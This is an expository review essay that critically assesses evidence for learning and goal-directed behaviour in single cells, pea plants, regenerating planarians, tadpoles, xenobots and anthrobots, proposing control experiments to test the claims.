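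Cells also seemed to remember for a day. After 24 hours in a drop of liquid, trained cells reacted sooner in a second session than untrained cells stored for the same time. This comparison used only five cells per group, and the other experiments used only 10 to 20. The team recorded the later sessions on video and had them independently rescored, with no significant disagreement, although independent rescoring is not the same as blind scoring.

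Hennessey and his co-authors reported three separate controls for sensitisation, although *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, a later theoretical paper that describes chemical circuits able to form associations, states that they did not rule it out. The experiment has not been independently repeated with larger groups.

Other findings in ciliates are mixed. Armus and colleagues reported in 2006 that *Paramecium* could associate light with a place where it received an attractive electrical stimulus. Early studies also suggested that *Tetrahymena*, a smaller relative, could learn to avoid light, but *Learning in a simple biological system* notes that another study failed to reproduce this.

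### Amoebae that crawl the wrong way

The largest modern data set comes from a team led by Ildefonso De la Fuente in Spain, which studied *Amoeba proteus*, a large freshwater amoeba. In an electric field, the amoeba crawls towards the negative pole (cathode). It also crawls towards nFMLP, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that bacteria release and that may indicate food. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019), the researchers exposed 180 cells to the field and the peptide together for 30 minutes, with the peptide at the positive pole (anode). Of these cells, 53 per cent moved towards the peptide and most of the rest moved towards the cathode.

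The team took 85 of the cells that had gone to the anode, rested them for five minutes in clean liquid and put them in a new chamber that had never held peptide. When the field came on, 82 per cent crawled to the anode again. Before training, practically every cell had gone to the cathode. In a further test with the poles swapped, 58 per cent of 50 cells still headed for the anode, so they were not just moving in a fixed direction. The cells that reverted did so after 44 minutes on average. A second species gave similar results.

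Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021), in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, repeated the procedure with three species. Of 458 cells, 55 per cent followed the peptide to the anode, and 78 per cent of the 217 retested moved to the anode again when there was no peptide.

In both studies, only cells that had already gone to the anode took the main test. It is unlikely that the team had merely picked out a minority that favoured the anode all along. Even if every cell left out of the retest had gone to the cathode, the 169 or so that chose the anode would make up 37 per cent of the original 458, whereas only about 4 per cent of untrained cells failed to go to the cathode.

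A change in how the cell responds to electric fields, with no link to food, is harder to rule out. De la Fuente and colleagues note that the peptide may cause some cells to migrate towards the anode instead of the cathode. Their controls make a simple version of this explanation unlikely. Fifty cells that encountered the peptide without the field afterwards went to the cathode as usual. In the later study, 55 cells encountered the field with the peptide at the cathode, and 98 per cent of them still went to the cathode when the field was applied alone.

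In that control, however, both stimuli drew the cells in the same direction, so the cells never had to crawl against the field. Half an hour of crawling against it might itself reverse a cell's electrical response, whatever had drawn the cell that way. The response does seem to be reversible, because some populations ignored the field or went to the anode without training, which led the team to test every batch beforehand. Two more control groups would help show whether the trained cells had learned an association. One would receive the field and the peptide in alternate periods, as often as the trained cells did, and the other would be drawn to the anode by something other than food.

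The electric field is also an odd choice of signal because it already controls where an amoeba goes, whereas Pavlov's sound meant little to his dogs at first. The experiment therefore tests whether food can override an existing response, not whether a neutral signal can come to trigger one. The training was a single long exposure, not a series of pairings. The researchers tracked each cell by hand and describe no blind scoring. They call the behaviour associative conditioning, but concede in both papers that it does not strictly qualify as classical Pavlovian conditioning until someone has run the remaining controls.

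Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues note that the movement of untrained amoebae, even those without a nucleus, depends on their path over roughly the previous 41 minutes, which is about as long as the conditioned response lasts. They present this as support for a cellular memory, but it could equally mean that amoebae tend to keep any pattern of movement for about that long, whether or not they have learned an association.

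### Two taps, one second apart

*Stentor* is better suited to this kind of test than an amoeba, since experimenters can deliver precise taps and record a simple response. Doan, Gershman and colleagues reported such a test in a 2026 preprint. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the team let a few dozen cells of *S. coeruleus* settle in dishes for several hours. It then gave them a weak tap, which made only a modest share contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. The team repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell needs to stretch out again.

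More of the cells contracted at the weak tap over roughly the first ten pairs, but the response declined with further pairs. Gershman told Refractor that the result suggests individual cells "can implement non-trivial learning algorithms". He also said it surprised him, because earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. He and his co-authors had described Gelber's work less cautiously.

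The rise fits both sensitisation and an association in which the weak tap comes to signal the strong one. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a series of strong stimuli can make an animal's responses rise and then fall without any pairing, because sensitisation builds up quickly and habituation then overtakes it. Refractor mentions no group that received the taps unpaired, so its account of the main result does not rule out sensitisation.

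An unpaired group would be easy to interpret. In the paired procedure, each weak tap comes 44 seconds after the last strong one. If the strong tap instead fell halfway between two weak ones, that gap would shrink to about 22 seconds. Sensitisation that fades with time would then be stronger at each weak tap, so responses to the weak tap should rise at least as much as in the paired group. If they did not rise, sensitisation would be a poor explanation. The backward order is harder to test, because a cell that has just contracted at a strong tap cannot show a response to a weak one a second later. Experimenters would have to train the cells in that order and then test them with weak taps alone.

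The decline is less informative. Cells may have habituated to the weak tap, as they do without any training, or they may have habituated to the strong tap, so that the weak one no longer predicted anything that mattered to them. Comparing how trained cells and cells that had received only strong taps respond to a few weak taps after a rest would help to separate these explanations.

### A warning from pea plants

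A striking report of associative learning in plants spread widely before anyone tried to repeat the experiment. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light shone from either the same arm or the opposite one. When the seedlings reached the fork, the fan ran without the light, and most grew into the arm where its position predicted light. Plants normally grow towards light, so the result suggested that a learned prediction had overridden this inborn tendency.

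Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, followed the same protocol with more plants and a fully blinded analysis, and found no effect of the fan. Gagliano and her colleagues replied that his version of the protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Peas may still be able to learn, but the evidence for the original claim is now much weaker, because it came from one small experiment that a larger one failed to confirm.

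Unlike the pea experiment, the amoeba work tested hundreds of cells and found a large effect, which the same team has obtained more than once. But repeating the work within one team would not reveal an error the team always makes, such as a bias in tracing the cells' tracks. Hennessey's experiment has better controls than either, but no one has repeated it at scale since 1979.

### What evidence would settle the matter

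Research on animals offers a standard to aim at. Bach's *Associative Learning Benchmarks* presents a specialist team's list of the best-established findings about conditioning, graded from AA to C. The top grade requires a finding to hold across laboratories and to generalise widely across species and kinds of outcome. A finding earns a C if one laboratory has credibly shown it several times but no other has. The amoeba result would get a C at best. In the case of Gelber's experiment, a second laboratory did find a response to the wire, though with a different measure, and the dispute is over what caused it.

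A convincing experiment in *Stentor* would compare paired taps with unpaired taps, randomly timed taps and strong taps alone, and have a computer score the videos without group labels. It could also vary the gap between the weak and strong taps, because learning in animals usually weakens as the gap between signal and outcome grows. Another check would be to add a second signal that never came before a strong tap, such as a flash of light too weak to make the cell contract. If the cells came to react to the weak tap but not to the flash, the change could not be a general rise in responsiveness. The two signals would have to swap roles in another group, in case cells learn about taps more easily.

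The simplest addition to Gelber's *Paramecium* design would be to transfer the trained cells to fresh liquid before the final test, as De la Fuente's team did with its amoebae. This would separate the cells from any leftover bacteria without stirring. The amoeba test should include every trained cell, not just those that had followed the peptide.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, since a cell might fail to learn simply because the stimuli meant nothing to it. The choice of species can matter too, as when Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce Jennings's work because they used a different species of *Stentor*. Philosophers and biologists scheduled a workshop in Edinburgh for November 2026 on the difficulties of designing such experiments. McGivernLab's *Events* page for the workshop describes it as unresolved whether researchers can apply methods developed for animals to microorganisms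 without changing them. But if every failed replication can be put down to the wrong species or protocol, no experiment could count against the claim that single cells learn. The pea dispute ran into this problem because the two sides argued about the protocol only after the results were in. Supporters and sceptics of learning in single cells could avoid it by agreeing on the species, stimuli and comparison groups before either side collects data.

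## Goals without brains: how flatworms and tadpoles rebuild their bodies

Levin's best-known experiments concern morphogenesis, the process by which cells build a body or organ of a particular shape. A planarian is a freshwater flatworm, about a centimetre long, that can regrow its whole body from a small piece and stops once the body is complete. Levin describes this as tissue pursuing a goal. Planarians and tadpoles have brains, unlike the organisms in the earlier sections, so his claim is about the rest of the body. A planarian that loses its head also loses its brain, and the trunk has to rebuild both.

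### What an engineer means by a goal

A thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense that requires no thoughts or wishes. If it is set to 20 degrees, that temperature is its set point, the state that a feedback system acts to restore after a disturbance. When the sensor reads 17 degrees, the 3-degree gap is the error signal, and the heater runs until the gap closes. Any system that has a set point, detects the error and acts to reduce it is goal-directed in this sense. *E. coli* qualifies because its chemotaxis circuit returns to the same level of activity after a change in food.

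A richer kind of goal-directedness would include reaching the same goal by new routes. A thermostat has only one action, so it can't close a window if the heater fails. Richer goal-directedness would also include a set point that can change while the rest of the machinery stays the same. A thermostat's set point can change this way, but only because a person can turn the dial. In *E. coli*, the resting activity is the ratio of two reaction rates, so changing it means changing the enzymes.

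A system can return to a state after a disturbance without having a set point. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but nothing in the bowl measures an error, and the only way to make the marble settle elsewhere is to reshape the bowl. Much of the argument over Levin's experiments is about whether a regenerating body is more like a thermostat or a marble in a bowl.

### How cells share a voltage

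Levin thinks the body's equivalent of the dial is partly electrical. A cell whose inside is less negative than its neighbours' is relatively depolarised, and one whose inside is more negative is hyperpolarised. The bioelectric pattern is the distribution of cells' resting voltages across a tissue. In a normal planarian, the head is depolarised relative to the tail.

Neighbouring cells influence each other's voltage through gap junctions, channels that join two cells and let ions and small molecules pass between them. Suppose two otherwise similar cells would rest at voltages *E*₁ and *E*₂ if they were separate. Once a junction joins them, the difference between their actual voltages is

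V₁ − V₂ = (E₁ − E₂) / (1 + 2k)

where *k* measures how easily current crosses the junction compared with the cell's outer membrane. If the cells would rest at −60 and −20 millivolts alone, they differ by 40 millivolts with the junction closed. The difference falls to about 13 millivolts when *k* is 1 and to about 2 when *k* is 10. Open junctions therefore smooth voltages over large areas, and blocking them breaks a tissue into smaller patches at different voltages.

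These voltages affect anatomy by changing how cells behave. For example, a change in voltage can alter how much calcium enters a cell, and calcium helps to switch genes on and off. According to the review *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* (2016), slow changes in resting voltage influence whether cells divide, specialise, migrate or die, in ordinary tissue as well as in stem cells.

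### Worms that keep growing two heads

A planarian trunk with both ends cut off normally regrows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Earlier work had suggested that voltage helps determine which end becomes which. The review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) describes how Oviedo and colleagues briefly blocked gap junctions in the species *Dugesia japonica* and obtained worms with a head at each end. Beane and colleagues also produced two-headed worms by depolarising the tissue with ivermectin, a drug that opens chloride channels. When they hyperpolarised the tissue with another drug, SCH-28080, the worms grew no head.

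Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, examined how long such a change lasts and whether worms that look unaffected really are. They cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, but the team left them to regenerate in plain spring water until the third week. A quarter of nearly 600 worms grew two heads, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear shape. The team then cut the worms again.

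| Worms cut again | Liquid after the new cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Water | All 100 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking | Water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking | Octanol | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% of 102 grew one head |
| Two-headed | The solvent for SCH-28080 alone | All 102 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking | SCH-28080 | 1% of 100 grew two heads |

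The two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads for months, until they were too small to cut. Octanol does not alter the worms' DNA, so the shape they rebuilt had changed without any change in the genome. In earlier work, silencing three gap-junction genes had produced the same two-headed bodies.

This permanence may have a simple explanation. Cutting both heads off a two-headed worm leaves a wound at each end, in tissue that was just behind a head. If such tissue tends to regrow a head, the worm will grow two heads every time.

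The normal-looking worms are harder to explain. They had one head and one tail, normal activity in the head and tail genes the team tested, and a normal distribution of dividing stem cells. Yet almost a quarter of them grew a second head after another cut in plain water, whereas untreated worms always regrow just one head. Chance seemed to play a part, since neighbouring pieces of the same worm could turn out differently.

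A voltage-sensitive dye did reveal that in the normal-looking worms that later grew two heads, the tail was depolarised, as a head is. The dye showed only the outermost layers of cells, and the analysis concentrated on worms that went on to grow two heads, so the results do not establish whether the voltage could have predicted which worms would do so.

The reset with SCH-28080 is better evidence that voltage is a cause rather than just a marker. The drug blocks an ion pump and makes planarian tissue more negative inside. A third of the treated two-headed worms regrew a single head, and they and their descendants kept doing so through at least four further rounds of cutting. A drug can have side effects, but earlier experiments produced the same voltage change by silencing the gene for the pump.

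Other changes to the body plan do not last. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2015) gave octanol to regenerating *Girardia dorotocephala*, a species with a pointed head. Some of the worms grew heads shaped like those of other planarian species, again with no change to the genome. Over the following weeks, the heads returned to their species' normal shape. If tissue has a target shape, the drug temporarily diverted these worms from it without changing it.

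### Heads that tolerate barium

Barium blocks the potassium channels that help keep the inside of a cell negatively charged. In 2019 Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported that *D. japonica* lost their heads in a barium solution and then, still in the solution, grew new heads that tolerated it. Planarians are unlikely to have encountered such high concentrations of barium during their evolution. Levin sees this as an example of tissue solving a new problem, because the cells had to find a workable combination of gene activity among an enormous number of possibilities.

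The 2019 team found relatively few genes whose activity had changed, including the gene for the ion channel TRPMa. But the team had pooled material from several worms, so it could not tell whether they had all adapted in the same way. It also did not compare them with worms regrowing heads in plain water, so some of the changes might have been due to regeneration alone.

Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) addressed both problems in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* by measuring gene activity in individual worms: 12 that had regrown heads in barium, 6 intact worms and 6 that had regrown from tail pieces in water. Only 132 of about 39,700 genes differed between the barium worms and the intact ones, and 42 of these also differed in the worms regrown from tails. The other 90 included genes for ion pumps and channels, which would be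 useful against barium because it disturbs the flow of ions.

A simpler account is that cells already have feedback systems that respond to disturbed ion levels, whatever the cause. If calcium builds up inside a cell, for example, the cell may make fewer of the proteins that let calcium in. Several such systems working independently could produce barium tolerance without the tissue searching for a solution.

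The new results fit this account at least as well as they fit a search. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two may represent a second solution, but two worms are too few to establish that. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data do not fit the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many. Worms that adapted alone also differed very little from worms that adapted in groups of 30.

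The team collected only worms that had fully regrown, so it would have missed any failed attempts. Evidence of a search would be a series of changes in gene activity that the tissue made and then reversed because they did not help. Measuring gene activity kills the worm, so nobody can follow one animal through the process. But sampling many worms at close intervals, including those that die, would give a rough picture of how gene activity changes.

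### Repairing a tadpole's face

The tadpole experiments test whether a vertebrate's tissue can correct a mistake it has never had to correct before. In 2012 Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disrupted an ion pump in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. The tadpoles developed a wide range of deformities, including misshapen or misplaced eyes, jaws and other facial organs. Many of these defects lessened as the tadpoles grew. *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, 2019) summarises the study as finding that some defects became normal before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. Popular accounts often go further and describe scrambled tadpoles that turn into largely normal frogs.

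Pinet's team, also at Tufts, then produced facial defects in four different ways and followed the tadpoles from about the time they started feeding. Among those exposed to the drug thioridazine as embryos, more than 60 per cent had severely malformed facial cartilage at first, but only 13 per cent did a few developmental stages later. Their nostrils went from more than 10 degrees out of position to less than 3. Tadpoles exposed to ethanol, or in which the team had blocked a gene needed for cartilage, also improved, but less.

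The fourth group, exposed to a drug called ICI 118,551, did not improve. At every stage, at least 90 per cent of these tadpoles had severely malformed or missing cartilage. Pinet and her co-authors concluded that tadpoles can reshape cartilage they already have but cannot make missing pieces. Even within a single animal, one misshapen eye could improve a great deal while the other did not.

Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found a limit on repair that missing parts do not explain. Tadpoles treated with ivermectin had a condensed lower jaw and abnormal facial muscles, and most of these defects persisted or got worse. Their eyes were normal in shape at first but later became abnormal. Ivermectin also reduced the number of nerves in the head and tail, while thioridazine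 caused extra nerve branching. The researchers suspect that nerves play a part in repair, so even this case may not show what tissue can do without a nervous system.

If there is a stored target, ivermectin may have altered it, since the same drug gives planarians a second head. But if a successful repair is taken as evidence of a target and a failed one as evidence that the target has changed, no result could count against the idea. To test it, researchers would have to measure the supposed target separately from the face it is meant to explain.

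### Stored shape or local signals?

In Levin's view, a tissue stores a representation of the shape it should have, compares its current state with it and acts to reduce the difference. *Counting with Cilia* (2022), a paper on basal cognition, summarises this as DNA encoding a process for reducing error rather than a fixed series of steps for building a body. The range of injuries that planarians recover from gives his view some support. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (2012) notes that the older literature records almost every conceivable cut, and that most of them result in a complete worm.

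Many developmental biologists would explain the same recovery without a stored shape. Suppose cells near the tail release a signal that weakens as it spreads forward, and each cell switches on different genes depending on how much reaches it. After a cut, cells at the rear wound start releasing the signal, a new gradient forms across the smaller piece, and the cells adjust to their new positions. Growth stops when neighbouring regions match. No cell needs information about the whole worm, just as no part of the slime mould needs the length of a route through the maze.

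In real planarians, signalling proteins called Wnts do much of this work. Voltage is another signal in this system. Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals*, found that depolarising a wounded piece for the first three hours was enough to alter the gene circuit that distinguishes its two ends and produce a second head.

Levin's team replies that existing Wnt models cannot explain why the two-headed form persists, why the outcome varies by chance or why changing the voltage resets it. The normal-looking worms lend this reply some support, because something in them affects their next regeneration without affecting their present anatomy. In that respect the voltage is like a thermostat's dial, which can be set to a new temperature before the room changes.

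The worm may store very little, however. In the model that Durant and colleagues propose, the stored state acts as a switch between a head and a tail, not as a picture of a whole worm. A signal that travels from head to tail through gap junctions normally ensures that a tail grows at the rear. Octanol interrupts the signal, and a head and a tail then compete at the rear wound. A depolarised tail keeps the signal from recovering, so the same competition takes place after every later cut. Hyperpolarising the tail lets the signal through again. The team thinks the voltage probably acts upstream of the genes that supply the details of how to build a head or a tail.

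In *Looking for keys in model organisms*, the philosopher Rorot (2026) argues that the cognitive interpretation of the planarian experiments rests partly on the results and partly on stipulation. Researchers start from what they know about brains, where electrical activity carries information, and look for matching features in other tissue. This can suggest good experiments, but a property borrowed from brains to describe the worm cannot then be independent evidence about how brains work. The experiments show that a voltage pattern affects anatomy and can last. Calling the pattern a memory is an interpretation, though a reasonable one if "memory" means only a lasting trace that affects what happens later.

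### What would tell them apart

The two interpretations overlap because local feedback can give a system a set point. Experiments can still test whether tissue corrects its shape relative to the whole body or only to its immediate surroundings.

Some apparent repair in tadpole faces could be a by-product of normal growth, which also changes the face's shape. *The cellular basis of cartilage growth and shape change* (2023) describes how the lower jaw and neighbouring cartilages gradually change shape over five to eight weeks while growing four to five times longer. Researchers could test this explanation by moving an eye too far forward in some tadpoles and too far back in others. If growth merely carries eyes forward, it would correct the eyes placed too far back and move the others further out of place. If both groups of eyes moved towards the normal position and stopped there, growth in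 one direction could not explain it.

Even if eyes corrected their position from both sides, they might be responding only to cues from the tissue around them. The researchers would also have to move a whole patch of face, with the eye in its normal place inside the patch. If the eye follows only local cues, it should stay in place within the patch. If it moves to where it belongs on the head as a whole, the tissue must be using information from farther away. That result would rule out the simplest local explanation, but it would not prove that the tissue stores a complete picture, because a signal that spans the head could also provide the information.

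In planarians, a first step would be for someone who did not know the worms' history to measure each worm's tail voltage and predict, before it was cut, how likely it was to grow a second head. A harder test would be to impose a new voltage pattern and specify beforehand the body plan it should produce, one that differs from the usual plan by more than a head in place of a tail. If the tissue built that body from several different starting points and rebuilt it after later cuts, the case for a rewritable target shape would be much stronger.

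### Do trained worms remember after losing their heads?

Whether flatworms retain learned behaviour when they regrow is a separate question from how voltage patterns affect their anatomy. James McConnell, the flatworm trainer mentioned in the previous section, reported with colleagues in 1959 that planarians trained to respond to light still showed the effects of training after regrowing their heads. He later fed trained worms to untrained ones in the hope of transferring the memory. Rubin (2026), introducing the article *Are Memories Transferable — or Edible?*, recounts how these experiments made McConnell a talk-show guest before he closed his laboratory in 1971.

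Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, returned to the question with a different task and software to track the worms. They kept groups of *D. japonica* for ten or eleven days in dishes with a rough floor, feeding them there every third day. Control worms went through the same routine in smooth dishes. The researchers later placed each worm alone in a rough dish with a spot of liver under a strong blue light. Planarians normally avoid light, so a worm would stay in the lit quarter of the dish only if it was feeding. The researchers recorded how long each worm took to complete three consecutive minutes there.

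Worms familiar with the rough floor started feeding sooner, and the difference lasted at least 14 days. That was long enough to cut off their heads and let new ones grow, which took about ten days. The evidence of memory after regrowth came from a "savings" test, which measures whether worms relearn faster after a brief reminder, so it did not show that they could remember without one. Levin's laboratory acknowledged on The Node, a website for developmental biologists, that a better protocol might produce a more robust memory.

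The experiment also excluded any worm that did not start feeding within an hour, which could bias the comparison if the exclusions fell unevenly between the groups. The worms may also have habituated to the rough floor rather than learned to associate it with food.

Tufts Now's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013) reports the researchers' suggestion that traces of the memory survived outside the brain and shaped the new brain. Those traces could still be stored in the nervous system, because a headless planarian keeps the nerve cords along its body and sensory cells in its skin. To show that non-neural tissue stores the memory, researchers would have to train worms, remove or disable the remaining nerves, and still find an effect after the whole nervous system had regrown.

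### The failure of light and shock

In September 2026 Kelso, Snyder and Gershman reported in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* that they could not reproduce the basic conditioning result on which McConnell's work depended. Gershman defends the evidence for learning in single cells, so he is not an obvious sceptic.

The team first copied a protocol that Allan Jacobson had used with *G. dorotocephala* in the 1960s. Twelve worms received 125 trials over two days, each with three seconds of light and a shock during the last second. Another 12 received lights and shocks in random alternation, as a control for sensitisation. Jacobson's trained worms had contracted at the light about 1.4 more times in each successive block of 25 trials. In the new experiment, responses stayed close to zero and declined slightly.

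The researchers then tried a recent protocol with longer flashes, in which 42 worms from two species received 24 trials over four days. They also replaced the light or the shock with ultraviolet light, which planarians can detect all over their bodies. For some experiments they collected worms from the Michigan river where McConnell probably got his. The worms did not learn in any of these experiments.

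Their check on scoring also raises doubts about the older literature. With Jacobson's protocol, two observers agreed on 92 per cent of trials, but on most of those neither had seen a contraction. When at least one reported a contraction, the other agreed only 22 per cent of the time. A computer analysis of the worms' body shapes in the recent protocol, which did not rely on anyone's judgement, also found no sign of learning.

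The failure weakens the claim that pairing light with shock reliably trains these two species. It also weakens the reports that worms kept this kind of training after losing their heads or passed it on to worms that ate them, because a worm cannot keep or pass on a response it never acquired. But it does not refute the older work. More than 50 papers between 1959 and 1971 reported successful conditioning, and Kelso and colleagues say they cannot explain why their results differ. Publication bias may explain part of the difference, but several laboratories had reported success independently.

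Shomrat and Levin's result is largely unaffected. They tried both of the species in the 2026 study but chose a third, *D. japonica*, as more suitable. Their task used no shocks and no light that the worms had to learn to respond to, and a computer tracked the worms. Kelso's team did not remove any heads or test familiarity with a rough floor, so they neither contradicted nor confirmed the 2013 finding.

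They also did not test mazes or tasks in which worms learn from the results of their own actions, so planarians may still learn in other ways. Their failure is not evidence about learning without neurons, because the animals they trained had intact brains. It also does not affect the evidence from two-headed worms, which is the number of heads.

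## Behaviour with no history of selection: xenobots, anthrobots and simple models

Natural selection can explain the abilities described so far, at least in outline. Bacteria that climbed gradients well left more descendants, and so did flatworms that regrew lost body parts. To find out what cells can do without such a history, Levin and his collaborators build biobots, small living constructs made from an organism's cells outside its body. No ancestor of the frog lived as a free-swimming ball of skin cells, so selection cannot have favoured anything that such a ball does as a whole. If the ball still behaves in an organised way, the ability must have another source.

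This behaviour could be a by-product of traits that individual cells evolved for other purposes, or it could come from a general capacity of cell groups to solve problems in whatever body they are in. In his interview with Craig, Levin argues that neither the genome nor the evolutionary history of biobots predicts how they behave. He has also proposed a non-physical source for such behaviour, an idea that drew more pushback than any of his others, according to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026).

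### Xenobots

Xenobots are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the frog whose embryos supply their cells. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) took tissue from very young embryos and put it in a liquid without calcium or magnesium, which separated the cells. Back in ordinary saline, the cells stuck together again and formed a ball within a day. The researchers then carved the ball with fine forceps and a hot wire. To make it move, they added tissue that was about to become heart muscle, which contracts by itself.

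A computer program designed the xenobots' shapes. It began with random arrangements of muscle and passive tissue, simulated how far each would travel in ten seconds, and repeatedly replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. The team built six xenobots from one of the resulting designs and stopped them from growing cilia, so that only muscle could move them. The xenobots crawled in the direction the simulation had predicted. They moved much less far when turned upside down, so the movement depended on the shape.

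The xenobots' movement is a poor example of behaviour without selection, because the program had selected their shape for movement over many simulated generations. Some of their behaviour was not designed. The simulation assumed that the muscle cells would contract at random times, but the real cells synchronised their contractions, which helped the xenobots move. However, heart muscle cells also synchronise in a heart.

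The next xenobots were made without muscle or carving. In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) let balls of frog cells develop on their own. The cells turned into skin and grew cilia, as they would have on a tadpole, and the balls swam. On an embryo, the cilia push away pathogens and spread mucus, according to Freethink's *The next generation of living machines*. The same strokes that drive fluid across an embryo's skin push a small loose ball through the fluid.

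These xenobots also repaired themselves. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* recounts that when the researchers cut them about halfway through, the wounds closed within 15 minutes, the balls became round again and none died. This looks like the restoration of a set point, but surface tension might also explain it, because sticky tissue tends to pull itself into a ball as a water droplet does. A better test would be to cut a xenobot carved into another shape. If it returned to that shape instead of a ball, surface tension could not be the explanation.

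The 2021 xenobots are also known for having a "memory", which the researchers built in by giving the cells a protein that changes permanently from green to red under light of a particular wavelength. Ten xenobots swam around a dish with one lit spot, and after two hours three of them glowed red, according to the University of Vermont's *Scientists create next generation living robots*. The colour records where a xenobot has been but doesn't affect its behaviour, so it is not a case of cognition.

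### Xenobots that make xenobots

The most widely reported result concerns reproduction. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put 12 ball-shaped xenobots into a dish six centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose frog cells. The xenobots pushed some of these cells into piles as they swam. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and within five days became new swimming balls. The researchers moved these to a fresh dish of loose cells, where they could make piles of their own.

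The process soon stopped. In four of five trials it produced only one new generation, and in the fifth it produced two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. The team then used a program to search for a better parent shape and found one resembling a C, whose opening catches loose cells. In three trials, C-shaped parents averaged three generations and reached four at most.

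When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without xenobots, no offspring formed, so something has to gather the cells. Any object that sweeps them into piles might work as well as a xenobot, because loose embryonic frog cells stick together when they meet and turn into ciliated skin by default. Researchers could test this with a small paddle moving at random.

The C-shaped parents also had ball-shaped offspring, so the shape that made them better parents was lost in a single generation, whereas in ordinary reproduction offspring tend to inherit what made their parents successful. Xenobots therefore cannot evolve by this route unless some feature of the parent, such as size, carries over. Kriegman and colleagues say that earlier xenobots gathered inert particles as a side effect of their movement, and the piles of cells seem to be the same side effect, with living cells in place of inert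 particles.

### Anthrobots

Frog embryos are unusually adaptable, so the xenobots might reveal little about other animals. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, therefore started with cells from the airways of adult humans. These cells line the windpipe and its branches, where their cilia sweep out mucus. Over two weeks in a gel, a single cell grows into a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside. The researchers dissolved the gel and moved the balls into liquid in a non-stick dish. Within about a week the cilia were on the outside and many of the balls were swimming.

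These anthrobots are between 30 and 500 micrometres across, travel 5 to 50 micrometres a second and live for 45 to 60 days. Nobody carved them or altered their genes. About half of the 2,281 balls the team followed never moved, although most of them had cilia.

An anthrobot's movement correlated with the arrangement of its cilia. Small round ones with an even coat of cilia stayed put or wiggled, probably because the strokes on opposite sides cancelled out. Larger ones with cilia all over mostly swam straight, and those with cilia bunched on one side mostly swam in circles. A drug that stops cilia from beating greatly reduced the movement. The arrangement of the cilia seems to explain most of what anthrobots do in an empty dish.

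Researchers grew a flat layer of human neurons, scratched a gap in it, and laid a clump of fused anthrobots across the gap. In five of ten attempts, the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days. Under all five, neurons grew across the gap until they were as dense as in the undamaged layer, while the rest of the scratch stayed largely open. A piece of agarose jelly laid on a scratch for four days did not cause this regrowth.

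The researchers placed the anthrobots at the wound. The anthrobots did not find it or form the bridge themselves, although Quanta Magazine describes them as clusters that "spontaneously start repairing damaged neural tissue". Agarose is also a weak comparison because it is not alive, and living cells release many substances to which their neighbours respond. A clump of ordinary airway cells without working cilia might have helped the neurons just as much. Gumuskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which property of the anthrobots is responsible. The repair is interesting for medicine whatever its cause, but it is not yet evidence that anthrobots solve a problem.

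### Gene activity and a first test of memory

*Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells* (2025) compared gene activity in uncarved xenobots and frog embryos of the same age. More than 500 genes were more active in the xenobots, and individual xenobots differed from one another more than embryos did. Sound also changed how the xenobots moved. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) tracks gene activity in anthrobots as they age.

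Changes in gene activity are to be expected, since cells constantly adjust which genes are active in response to their chemical and mechanical surroundings. The greater variation among xenobots is harder to interpret. The cells could be trying out different states, as Levin suggests for planarians in barium, or they could have lost the signals that regulate tissues in an embryo. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether the variation narrows over time towards states in which the xenobots survive longer or move better.

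In 2021, the primer *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* described xenobots as having an "unknown learning capacity". Cowing (2026) has since reported tests of their memory in a preprint, *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*. The team briefly exposed xenobots to an extract of frog embryo cells or to ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Each exposure changed the paths the xenobots swam but not how their cilia beat, and each caused distinct, lasting changes in gene activity and calcium signals.

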